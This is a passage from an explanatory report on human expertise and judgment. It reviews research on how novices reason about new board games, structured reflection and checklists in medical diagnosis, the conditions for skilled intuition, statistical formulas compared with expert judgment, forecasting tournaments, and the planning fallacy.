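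In this report's terms, an adaptive expert has a usable internal model as well as a set of learned responses. The distinction is plausible but hard to measure. Some researchers survey people on how willing they are to try new approaches or question what they know. The answers may reflect confidence or modesty more than an ability to solve new problems. Other researchers set an unfamiliar task and call those who succeed adaptive. That label doesn't explain their success unless the researchers had separate evidence of adaptability beforehand.

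It is also hard to know whether a task is equally new to everyone. An expert who seems to invent a solution may have met something similar years ago. In Bilalić and colleagues' experiments, the most flexible players were also the highest rated, and the researchers attribute their flexibility to richer knowledge. A convincing test of adaptive expertise would have to compare people with similar experience and equal skill at routine tasks, and show that those with a better understanding of their procedures cope better when the procedures stop working.

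### Playing a game for the first time

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied what people do before they have any expertise. They created 121 board games in which two players place pieces on a grid and usually try to make a line. The games differed in board size, line length and other rules. In some, a player who completed a line lost. More than 1,000 people took part.

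The paper's model of a beginner, which Collins and colleagues call "flat", looks one move ahead. For each legal move, it estimates how much the move would advance the player's own line and how much it would block the opponent's. It then chooses with some randomness, favouring moves with higher estimates. In a game of four in a row, such a player can complete a line or block one, but may not foresee that a move that makes no immediate threat will allow two threats at once a few turns later.

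To judge whether a game is fair, the model simulates about six complete games between two such players and counts who wins. Collins and colleagues call the model "fast" because it runs so few simulations. Each simulated game may last many moves, but the model doesn't go back and simulate what would have happened if the players had chosen differently.

In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of new games and estimated how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was. The fast and flat model explained 81% of the variation in their average judgments, about as much as any model could, given how consistent the judgments were. A model that searched about five moves deep and evaluated positions in a more refined way explained 65%, and one that moved at random explained 47%. People's judgments were also fairly accurate. In the 78 games where the researchers could work out the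 result of perfect play, that result explained 62% of the variation in the judgments.

Another 302 people played 40 of the games, plus tic-tac-toe, and made 9,892 moves. The flat model predicted their moves better than the deeper model or the random one. It was less accurate for tic-tac-toe, which people already know, and for games where completing a line loses. Near the end of a game, deeper models predicted moves about as well, perhaps because there were fewer moves left to consider.

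Looking one move ahead still counts as planning, but it is shallow. In the four-in-a-row study by van Opheusden and colleagues, the fitted planning depths were greater and rose with practice. Together, the two studies suggest that people begin a new game with a rough evaluation and a short look ahead, and improve both as they learn what to notice, rather than starting with deep search and then replacing it with intuition.

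The games were partly familiar, since most people have played tic-tac-toe or something like it and know without being taught that a longer line is usually better. Collins and colleagues leave open whether their model would extend to chess or Go, or to entirely new kinds of games. Their participants also played each game only once, and might have searched more deeply if more had depended on the result.

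### When the internal model is wrong too

Planning in a new situation requires an internal model that stays accurate when familiar patterns no longer apply. Board games suit planning unusually well because the rules determine exactly what each move does. A player can imagine a position nobody has ever seen and be certain that it is legal, but may still misjudge who is winning or what the opponent will do.

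Elsewhere, the model has to come from experience, so it may fail in the same cases as intuition. Bilalić and colleagues discuss a study by Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner in which expert bushfire fighters gave opposite predictions of how a fire would spread when the same problem appeared in different contexts. Only one senior expert resolved the contradiction. A commander who compared plans using such predictions could reason carefully and still choose badly, because the context had already determined how he expected the fire to spread.

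Small errors also build up. If each step of a prediction has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a five-step prediction has a 59% chance of being right throughout. At 70% per step, the chance falls to 17%. Looking further ahead with a poor model therefore makes a prediction more detailed but much less likely to be right throughout.

A planner with a wrong model can also make stranger mistakes than someone acting from habit, because a plan may rest on a prediction that nobody has checked. People who doubt their model can limit their plans to a step or two and choose actions they can reverse. They can also watch for early signs that a prediction was wrong, as the commander at the plastics factory did by watching the smoke.

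## Experiments on reflection in medical diagnosis

Medicine is a convenient field for testing whether reflection can correct a misleading first idea. Researchers can write a case with a known answer, give it to a hundred doctors, and randomly assign some to answer at once and others to reflect. The question also matters in practice. Up to one in five diagnoses in emergency medicine may be wrong, according to *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024).

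A written case usually contains everything the doctor needs for the diagnosis. In a clinic, the doctor also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Most of these experiments therefore test how doctors interpret evidence, not how they collect it.

### How structured reflection works

Most of the positive results come from a procedure that the medical education researchers Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt call deliberate reflection. *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2023) describes the steps. The doctor reads the case and writes down a first diagnosis. She then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect if it were right but that the case doesn't mention. Next she supposes the diagnosis is wrong, names an alternative, and makes the same three lists for it. She repeats this for any other disease she wants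 to consider, then ranks the candidates and chooses one.

One of their cases is a 48-year-old former heavy smoker who has had three sudden attacks during exertion. In the latest, he was coughing and short of breath, and his chest felt tight. His lungs wheeze, but his chest X-ray is clear. A fourth-year medical student's lists included these entries:

| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but absent | Rank |
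|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, attacks after exercise | Age at first attack, no allergies | Longer out-breaths | 1 |
| Blood clot in the lung | Breathlessness, smoking | Clear X-ray, normal neck veins | Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Long history of smoking, middle age | Symptoms come and go | Persistent cough, phlegm | 3 |

This is deliberation but not planning. The student needs an internal model to predict which symptoms a disease would cause, and she uses the predictions to compare possible explanations of the patient's condition, not possible actions. To plan, she would have to work out what might happen if she treated the man for asthma at once or sent him for a scan first, but the trials end before that decision.

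### Simple, complex and misleading cases

In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) gave 16 cases to 42 doctors training in internal medicine in Brazil. Each doctor diagnosed some of the cases by pattern recognition and others by reflecting, with simple and complex cases in both groups. Reflection made no reliable difference over all the cases. It improved accuracy on the complex cases and didn't change it on the simple ones, but this contrast was only just statistically reliable (p is about 0.04). In a review of the field, *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, Mamede and Schmidt (2017) put the gain on complex cases in this trial and a similar one at close to 40% or more, relative to intuitive diagnosis.

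A similar trial included medical students as well as residents. Reflection again helped the residents only on complex cases. It helped the students on simple cases, but on complex ones they did worse when they reflected than when they answered intuitively.

Mamede's group then tested whether reflection could correct availability bias, in which doctors who have recently seen a disease may think of it too readily when another patient has similar symptoms. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents in Rotterdam first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had a different cause. Finally, they went through those four again using structured reflection.

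| Average score (maximum 4) | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Other cases, quick diagnosis | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Lookalikes, quick diagnosis | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| Lookalikes, after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The lookalikes misled the second-year residents, as expected, and reflection restored most of their lost accuracy. But the first-year residents did better on the lookalikes than on the other cases, which availability bias doesn't explain. The residents also reflected only on the lookalikes. They might have improved just as much by reflecting on the other cases, which would mean that reflection didn't correct the bias in particular.

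Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues produced the same bias using Wikipedia in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014). Thirty-eight residents read the entry on one of two diseases, and six hours later diagnosed cases in what seemed to be an unrelated study. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other. Reflection again restored their accuracy. However, when Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) used Mamede's method with 117 residents, they found no significant bias. Recent experience can mislead doctors, but not reliably, even when researchers design the cases for that purpose.

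### Telling doctors to slow down

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) found in *The etiology of diagnostic errors* that simply telling doctors to take their time made almost no difference to their accuracy. They gave 20 cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. In 2010 they told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and in 2011 they told 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group diagnosed 44.5% of the cases correctly and the reflective group 45.0%.

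The two groups came from successive years, so the comparison wasn't randomized. A bigger problem is that the second instruction barely changed what the residents did. They took 89 seconds per case instead of 69, and Mamede and Schmidt object that 20 extra seconds is too little for careful reflection. The result is good evidence that a general instruction to reflect achieves little, but poor evidence about whether careful reflection helps.

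In both groups, residents took 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong. As with slow moves in professional chess, this is probably because hard cases take longer. A study of an American certification exam in internal medicine supports this explanation, since residents who spent more time on complex cases were more often right.

Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues gave more specific instructions, with mixed results. In their first experiment, reflection led to more accurate diagnoses than intuition. In the second, with almost 400 participants, it made no difference. Participants in that experiment had to name the three most likely diagnoses and then list findings for and against each. Mamede and Schmidt argue that this procedure left little room for the new ideas that should arise when the evidence contradicts a first diagnosis. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it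 needs a separate test.

Some independent evidence suggests that the order of the steps matters. In experiments with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, students who listed features before naming a diagnosis did no better than students who relied on resemblance to earlier examples. Students who named a diagnosis first and then checked it against a list of features did better than both groups. Those who began with features also listed more features that pointed to wrong diagnoses. A first guess seems to help people decide which evidence is relevant, just as recognition helps chess players decide which lines to search.

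The written lists may not be essential, though. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge a study in which people who simply went through the case again improved as much as those who used the full procedure.

### Checklists

A checklist takes less time than structured reflection, but its effect depends on its contents. Shimizu and colleagues tested two kinds on medical students. One contained questions about the students' own thinking, such as whether they had considered the flaws of mental shortcuts. The other listed diseases that could cause the symptoms. Only the disease list improved diagnoses, and it did so on complex cases.

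Sibbald and colleagues found that doctors also need to be able to look at the evidence again when they check a diagnosis. Residents examined a simulator that imitates a patient's heart and lungs, made a diagnosis, and then went through a checklist of the main parts of a heart examination. The checklist helped only those who could re-examine the simulator.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a list of possible diseases omits the correct diagnosis. They randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients with shortness of breath, either with or without help. Some students had a list of 17 diseases, which included the correct diagnosis for only half of the cases. The researchers warned these students that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list.

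| Help given | Correct diagnoses | Confidence (10–100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Instruction to write down and rank possible diagnoses | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Same instruction, plus a list with the answer | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Same instruction, plus a list without the answer | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

The instruction to consider alternatives made no reliable difference by itself, so the gain came from the contents of the list. The drop from 49% to 43% could easily be chance. Even if it is real, on these averages a list would do more good than harm as long as it contained the answer in at least about one case in five. Overconfidence is a greater concern, because students with an incomplete list were more confident than students with no help but no more accurate.

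### When reflection makes a diagnosis worse

A doctor who reconsiders may replace a correct diagnosis as well as a wrong one. Suppose reflection corrects 20% of wrong first diagnoses and spoils 5% of right ones. An initial accuracy of 50% would rise to 57.5%, but one of 90% would fall to 87.5%. Reflection could therefore improve accuracy on hard cases and slightly reduce it on easy ones, even if these rates were the same for both.

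Average scores combine the right answers people abandon with the wrong ones they correct, so they don't show how many right answers are lost. The residents in the 2008 trial did about as well on simple cases with reflection as without it, so they can't have lost many more right answers than they gained. The evidence of harm is clearer among people who know less, such as the students who did worse when they reflected on complex cases. They may have thought of more alternatives without knowing enough to reject the wrong ones.

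In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, 14 people diagnosed X-rays of bones and joints, then went through a checklist and could change their answers. Three did worse afterwards, including one who fell from 80% to 40% correct, and nobody improved. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it shows that checking can lead people to abandon correct answers.

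Results for students are mixed. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) tested a short and a long version of guided reflection with 186 students, and neither improved accuracy. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) found that final-year students benefited from reflection when diagnosing skin diseases.

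### Unchecked intuition or missing knowledge

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, argues that many diagnostic errors start with a quick intuitive judgment that the doctor fails to check. He recommends teaching doctors to recognize common biases and to switch to slower analysis when they might be at risk. Geoffrey Norman, who led the Canadian study of slowing down, thinks that slow reasoning produces errors too and that the main problem is knowledge. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman (2024) attributes errors to a lack of access to the right knowledge, not to faulty processing. (The two camps overlap, and Mamede has written papers with both men.)

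Reviews of real errors seem to support Croskerry, but reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may see bias because they are looking for it. Mark Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors in 2005 and linked about two-thirds to a cognitive bias, most often premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early). Laura Zwaan and colleagues later gave specialists in diagnostic error case histories in which two diagnoses were equally likely. The specialists found twice as many biases when they learned that the doctor had been wrong, although the doctor's reasoning was the same. They also hardly agreed on which biases were present.

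If unrecognized bias were the main cause of diagnostic errors, teaching doctors about biases should reduce them. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* concludes that such courses have had little or no effect on diagnosis whenever researchers measured it. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* still attributes errors largely to bias, and cites an experiment in which students who had learned about biases did better on five cases. But the researchers had built common biases into those cases, so those students had a good idea what to look for.

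Giving doctors more specific knowledge has worked better. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria had 91 residents compare either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. A week later, the researchers tried to bias the residents with a single case. Those who had not compared the relevant diseases were twice as likely to misdiagnose a similar-looking case as the disease in that first case.

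Researchers at two Dutch university hospitals compared knowledge and extra thinking more directly in 2024. They first measured how well 68 residents knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases. A week later, the residents diagnosed cases, some of which had a misleading feature near the beginning. Residents who knew more were less likely to be misled. Both the more and the less knowledgeable residents slowed down on the misleading cases and were less confident about them. The less knowledgeable residents apparently sensed a problem, but the extra time they took didn't make up for what they didn't know.

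These results favour Norman, but he has more trouble explaining why reflection helps. The residents in the 2008 trial got no new facts when they reflected, so they must already have known enough to solve the cases they got right only by reflecting. Norman can reply that they had the knowledge but had not retrieved it, which his phrase "lack of access" could cover. But his view is then close to that of Croskerry, who also thinks that doctors often fail to use what they know when they accept a first impression.

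Norman seems to be right that general advice to slow down or watch for biases does little, and that reflection helps only people who know enough about the diseases. Croskerry is right that doctors can get a quick diagnosis wrong when they could have done better. The experiments can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose difficult or misleading cases.

### Deciding when to reflect

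Reviews that combine the trials find a modest benefit. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) estimated that guided reflection improves diagnosis by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52), which would move an average doctor to about the 65th percentile. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) reviewed 26 studies and found small improvements. A more recent review of 17 studies on reducing bias found mixed results, and none of those studies had looked at decisions in a clinical setting.

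People who learn the procedure also do not always keep using it. In *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection* (2024), students who had learned it later remembered more of the relevant findings in three new cases, which suggests that they had reasoned more reflectively. They did not remember more in three other cases, which the researchers described as difficult.

Structured reflection also takes time, so doctors can't use it for every patient. Steven Pauker and John Wong wrote in an editorial on the 2010 trial that doctors must apply it selectively, and that the trial didn't show how to tell when a useful shortcut has become a harmful bias (covered in Reuters Health, 2010, *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*). A doctor has to estimate what reflection would add, which is its value of computation, before doing it.

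Sandra Monteiro and colleagues let residents choose which of their diagnoses to reconsider, to test how well doctors make that choice. Mamede and Schmidt report that the residents reconsidered only 8%, although their accuracy was only about 60%. The diagnoses they chose had an average score of 0.64 out of 2, compared with 1.20 for all diagnoses, so the residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong. Reconsidering raised the average for those diagnoses to 0.90, but because the residents reconsidered so few, their overall average rose only from 1.20 to 1.22.

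## Fields where outcomes are noisy or feedback is poor

The residents who chose which diagnoses to reconsider had at least a rough sense of where they had gone wrong. Daniel Kahneman had no such sense when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s. After field tests and an interview, he felt sure he could tell how well each candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this kind of confidence the illusion of validity.

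Gary Klein started from the opposite experience, since the fire commanders he interviewed made quick decisions that mostly seemed to work. He and Kahneman spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report finding surprisingly little to disagree about.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) concludes that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning that observable cues reliably predict what will happen. People must also have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

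Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went back over specific cases with them and identified the cues the nurses had used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

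Stock picking fails the first condition, validity. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price, so practice can't teach a trader to see the rise coming. A high-validity field can still have uncertain outcomes. Kahneman and Klein count poker as high-validity because better play wins more over time, even though luck decides many hands.

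People can't tell from their own confidence whether the two conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, whatever its quality. An interviewer who reads that a candidate is energetic, and then hears the candidate say so, becomes more confident without learning much. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right only about 70% of the time. The field's predictability and the expert's opportunity to learn it are safer guides than the expert's confidence.

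The psychologist James Shanteau had already looked for the tasks in which experts do well. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers who admired experts and researchers who found them flawed were both right, but had told only part of the story. Kahneman and Klein summarize his review of occupations:

| Evidence of expertise | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good performance | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
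| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Most of the experts who perform poorly have to predict what people will do, while many of those who perform well examine things that don't change during the examination. But an occupation is a crude unit of comparison, because skill can vary between tasks within the same job. A psychiatrist may be good at calming a frightened patient and bad at predicting which patients will become violent.

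Kahneman and Klein think that experts are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may know whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst gains confidence from plenty of feedback on the first question, and can easily carry that confidence over to the second.

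### Why noise defeats learning

Suppose a manager wants to know which of two ways of choosing staff works better, and every hire either succeeds or fails. The number of people she has to hire by each method is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The constant comes from two conventional standards. If the methods are equally good, she should wrongly conclude that they differ only 5% of the time (the significance level). If they do differ, she should detect it 80% of the time (the power).

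| True success rates | Hires needed by each method |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 |
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 |

If she hires 20 people a year, half by each method, she can tell a 90% success rate from a 50% one in less than two years, but telling 55% from 50% would take her about 156 years.

She doesn't need that much proof to benefit from experience, since she could favour whichever method has the better record so far. After 20 hires by each, a method with a 90% success rate would almost certainly be ahead of one with 50%. A method with a 55% success rate would be ahead of the 50% one only about 62% of the time, counting a tie as half, which is slightly better than a coin toss. She would probably have formed a firm opinion long before making that many hires.

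Real decisions are harder than this example. A manager sees dozens of cues in each candidate, may wait years to learn how a hire turned out, and rarely learns anything about the people she rejected. A bank, by contrast, can use statistics on the combined records of many thousands of loans to find patterns too weak for any loan officer to learn from a single career.

### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

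Seeing more cases averages out noise, but it doesn't correct misleading feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a physician in early 20th-century New York who was famous for recognizing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues before each diagnosis without washing his hands in between, so he gave them typhoid and his diagnoses always proved correct.

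Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, trace such errors to a mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they use what they learned. If the mismatch is only random, the environment is still kind, though heavy noise may make it hard to predict. In a wicked environment the mismatch is systematic, so a larger sample may not help.

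Feedback in hiring can be poor in several ways. A company that rejects everyone with a low test score never finds out whether those people would have done well. If it gives its hires excellent mentors, they may succeed because of the mentors, and the test will look better than it is. The test may also lose its value without anyone noticing if a local university lowers its standards and the strongest applicants disappear.

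Deliberation doesn't remove this problem. The typhoid physician could have planned each patient's treatment in detail, but his internal model came from the same corrupted record as his intuition. He needed different evidence, which he could have got by predicting who would fall ill without touching them. A company can do something similar by hiring a few applicants it would normally reject.

### Formulas against professional judgment

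In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included success in school, violence, and whether patients relapsed. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons of formulas with professionals. The formulas were clearly better in 63, the professionals were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. A tie still favours the formula if it is cheaper, but the results don't support the popular claim that formulas always win. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023), Mellers, McCoy and colleagues describe the formulas' average advantage in this kind of research as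 consistent but small, at 0.12 standard deviations.

The advantage seems to be much larger in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 17 studies in which people and formulas used closely matched information about the same applicants. Formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better, even when the people were experts who knew the job and the organization well. Kuncel and colleagues write that people are good at collecting information but much worse at combining it.

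In medicine, whether diagnostic rules or doctors do better depends on how bad one considers a missed diagnosis compared with an unnecessary treatment. A rule that labels more patients as ill will miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) concludes that differences between rules and doctors probably reflect how readily each labels a patient as ill.

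None of the formulas that outperformed people involves planning ahead. A hiring formula multiplies each test score by a fixed weight and adds up the results, without simulating the applicant's first month or comparing possible chains of events. The people weren't all relying on quick impressions, since the judgments that Kuncel and colleagues studied included decisions by groups that met to reach a consensus. The research is therefore evidence against informal deliberation as well as intuition, and it gives no reason to think that more planning would have made people's judgments as accurate as the formulas.

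### Why consistency alone helps

A formula may predict better than a person because it uses better weights, or because it applies the same weights every time. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, separated these two explanations. He used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's own judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then used this model to make the predictions.

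Most of the psychologists were less accurate than the models of themselves. The average correlation with the true diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models. The models also tended to be more accurate than the psychologists when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

His equations explain how a copy can beat the original. A model's accuracy depends on how closely its predictions match those of the best possible weighted formula (0.68 on average) and how well that formula predicts the diagnosis (0.46):

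accuracy of the model = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31.

The psychologist departs from the model in some cases. The correlation between their judgments and the model's was 0.77, which reduces the psychologist's accuracy. But some of the departures reflect real insight into combinations of scores that the model ignores, which adds about 0.05:

accuracy of the psychologist = 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.29,

very close to the measured average. The psychologists did have some insight that their models lacked, but they lost more through inconsistency than they gained from it. Tiredness, boredom and distraction can all lead a person to judge the same test scores differently on different days.

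Averaging people's judgments also removes much of this random error, because one person's errors are unlikely to coincide with everyone else's. The average judgment of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis. A model of that average did no better (0.33), as we would expect if the models of individual psychologists had helped mainly by removing noise.

Consistency, however, was only a small part of the formulas' advantage. A simple formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44, so most of the gap between people and formulas came from how they used the cues. The exact weights mattered little, since this formula weighted all five scales equally. According to CogSci Summaries, a review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl reports that the formula was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for human judges, and that judges still did worse after extensive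 practice. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Robyn Dawes argued that formulas can be very useful even with equal or random weights. A person who knows which cues matter, and in which direction, can get most of the benefit by adding them up the same way each time.

### Political forecasts

Philip Tetlock spent about 15 years collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better than most of the experts. Kahneman and Klein add that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They think such forecasting is impossible, and ask what anyone could have predicted about the 20th century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls.

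Tetlock also tested whether looking ahead helped. He asked some experts to imagine in detail how several different futures, such as the break-up of Canada, might come about. The probabilities they then gave these futures added up to well over 100%, although only one of the futures could happen. Imagining each future in detail had made it seem more likely. A detailed chain of events is easy to picture, but each added event makes the whole chain less probable.

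Forecasters did better over shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which five university groups forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. It scored them by the squared difference between the probabilities they gave and what happened, which penalized confident mistakes far more than cautious ones. A group that included Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers to make forecasts and won every year. The most accurate 2% of these volunteers became known as superforecasters.

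Mellers and colleagues report that a short online course improved forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 11% each year. The course taught them to average the available polls and models, watch for overconfidence, and find several groups of similar past cases. For example, someone forecasting whether a ceasefire will last six months might first look up how many earlier ones did. Working in teams also helped, as did putting the best forecasters together.

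In the researchers' statistical model, over half of the improvement from these measures came from reducing noise, the problem Goldberg had found in his psychologists. The researchers had expected most of it to come from reducing bias. The group also combined the forecasts mathematically, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. When forecasters had relied on different information, the group moved the average further from 50%, perhaps from 70% to 90%, because several independent reasons to expect an event are stronger than one.

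Formulas could not simply replace the forecasters the way they can replace loan officers. An analyst predicting the effects of the Syrian civil war has only one such war to study, and earlier wars differ from it in many ways. People had to decide which past cases were relevant and notice when circumstances changed. Superforecasters no doubt also thought about how events might unfold. The improvements the tournament measured came largely from other sources, but it didn't measure what this look-ahead contributed, so look-ahead may still have helped.

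### Structured interviews

An ordinary job interview has many of the features that make judgment unreliable. Interviewers ask different candidates different questions, form an early impression, and rarely find out how the rejected candidates would have done. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and the interviewer scores each answer on a fixed scale. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that scores from structured interviews correlate with job performance at 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

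Kahneman designed an early version for the Israeli army after his failure with the officer candidates. He told interviewers to ask factual questions about six traits, such as punctuality and sociability, and score each trait before starting the next. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them close their eyes at the end and guess how good a soldier the recruit would be. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he recalls that the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and that the final guess did just as well.

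Intuition was therefore useful once a procedure had made interviewers collect the right information. Like the structured reflection that helped doctors, the procedure is deliberation without planning, but it comes before the judgment rather than after it.

### The planning fallacy

Planning performs worst when people use it to predict how long their own projects will take. In the 1970s, Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school textbook about decision making. Each member privately estimated how much longer the team would need, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked a colleague who knew the field how long similar teams had taken. The colleague, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight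 years to finish the book.

In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it in 1994 by asking psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 48.6.

More detailed planning can make the error worse. Buehler and Griffin later found that people who wrote a specific plan for their Christmas shopping expected to finish earlier than other people, but finished no earlier. A plan usually describes how things will go if nothing interferes. Small risks add up over many steps, so a project can be likely to run late even when each stage is likely to finish on time.

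Detail can also help, though. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people gave longer and more realistic estimates of how long a task would take after listing all its parts. Listing the parts reminds people of work they had forgotten, whereas a step-by-step plan may encourage them to picture everything going smoothly.

Comparing a project with past cases is a more dependable remedy because past delays include those caused by problems nobody had thought to list. But people don't readily do this. Buehler and colleagues found that students remained too optimistic when they merely remembered earlier assignments. Their predictions became realistic when they also had to explain how those experiences applied to the current assignment.

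These results are about using plans as forecasts. A builder still needs a plan to order materials and decide who works when, but should estimate the finishing date from how long similar buildings took. Klein's premortem is meant to improve the plan itself. Team members imagine that their project has already failed disastrously, then spend two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein both recommend it, because people think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain and because members of a committed team tend to keep their doubts to themselves. The exercise makes people look for interruptions that an ordinary plan leaves out, though thinking of more criticisms doesn't guarantee a better plan.

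### What formulas need in order to work

Klein and other researchers who study experts at work object that the quality of a formula depends on the conditions for building it. Kahneman and Klein list five conditions. The builders must know which variables to include, have a reliable way to measure the outcome, and have a body of similar cases. The benefits must justify the expense, and circumstances must be unlikely to change so much that the formula becomes obsolete. Personal loans meet these conditions well, while the pumping station fire met hardly any of them.

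Even a good formula can miss a rare but decisive fact. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But people make such exceptions too often. If professionals reliably recognized exceptions, departing from a formula would make them more accurate, yet Kuncel and colleagues report that such departures usually add little or nothing. It makes sense to allow exceptions only for plainly decisive facts, and to record how they turn out.

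People are also better than formulas at some of the work that comes before the calculation. No formula could have used the signs of infection in newborn babies until researchers learned from nurses what to look for. Goldberg, whose results greatly improved the reputation of formulas, thought experts should spend their time finding new cues and better ways to combine them.

Imposing a procedure can even do harm where cues are strong and experts have learned them well. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, sometimes after reading a list of the visible features. The list helped residents, who might otherwise have overlooked something. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with it, probably because it drew their attention to irrelevant features they would normally ignore.

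Kahneman and Klein agree that people should keep supervising any formula that replaces human judgment, though supervisors tend to become less watchful when a machine makes the decisions. Someone has to notice when new cases no longer resemble the ones the formula was based on. A lending formula, for instance, may stop working once applicants learn which answers raise their scores.

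## Opponents who adapt

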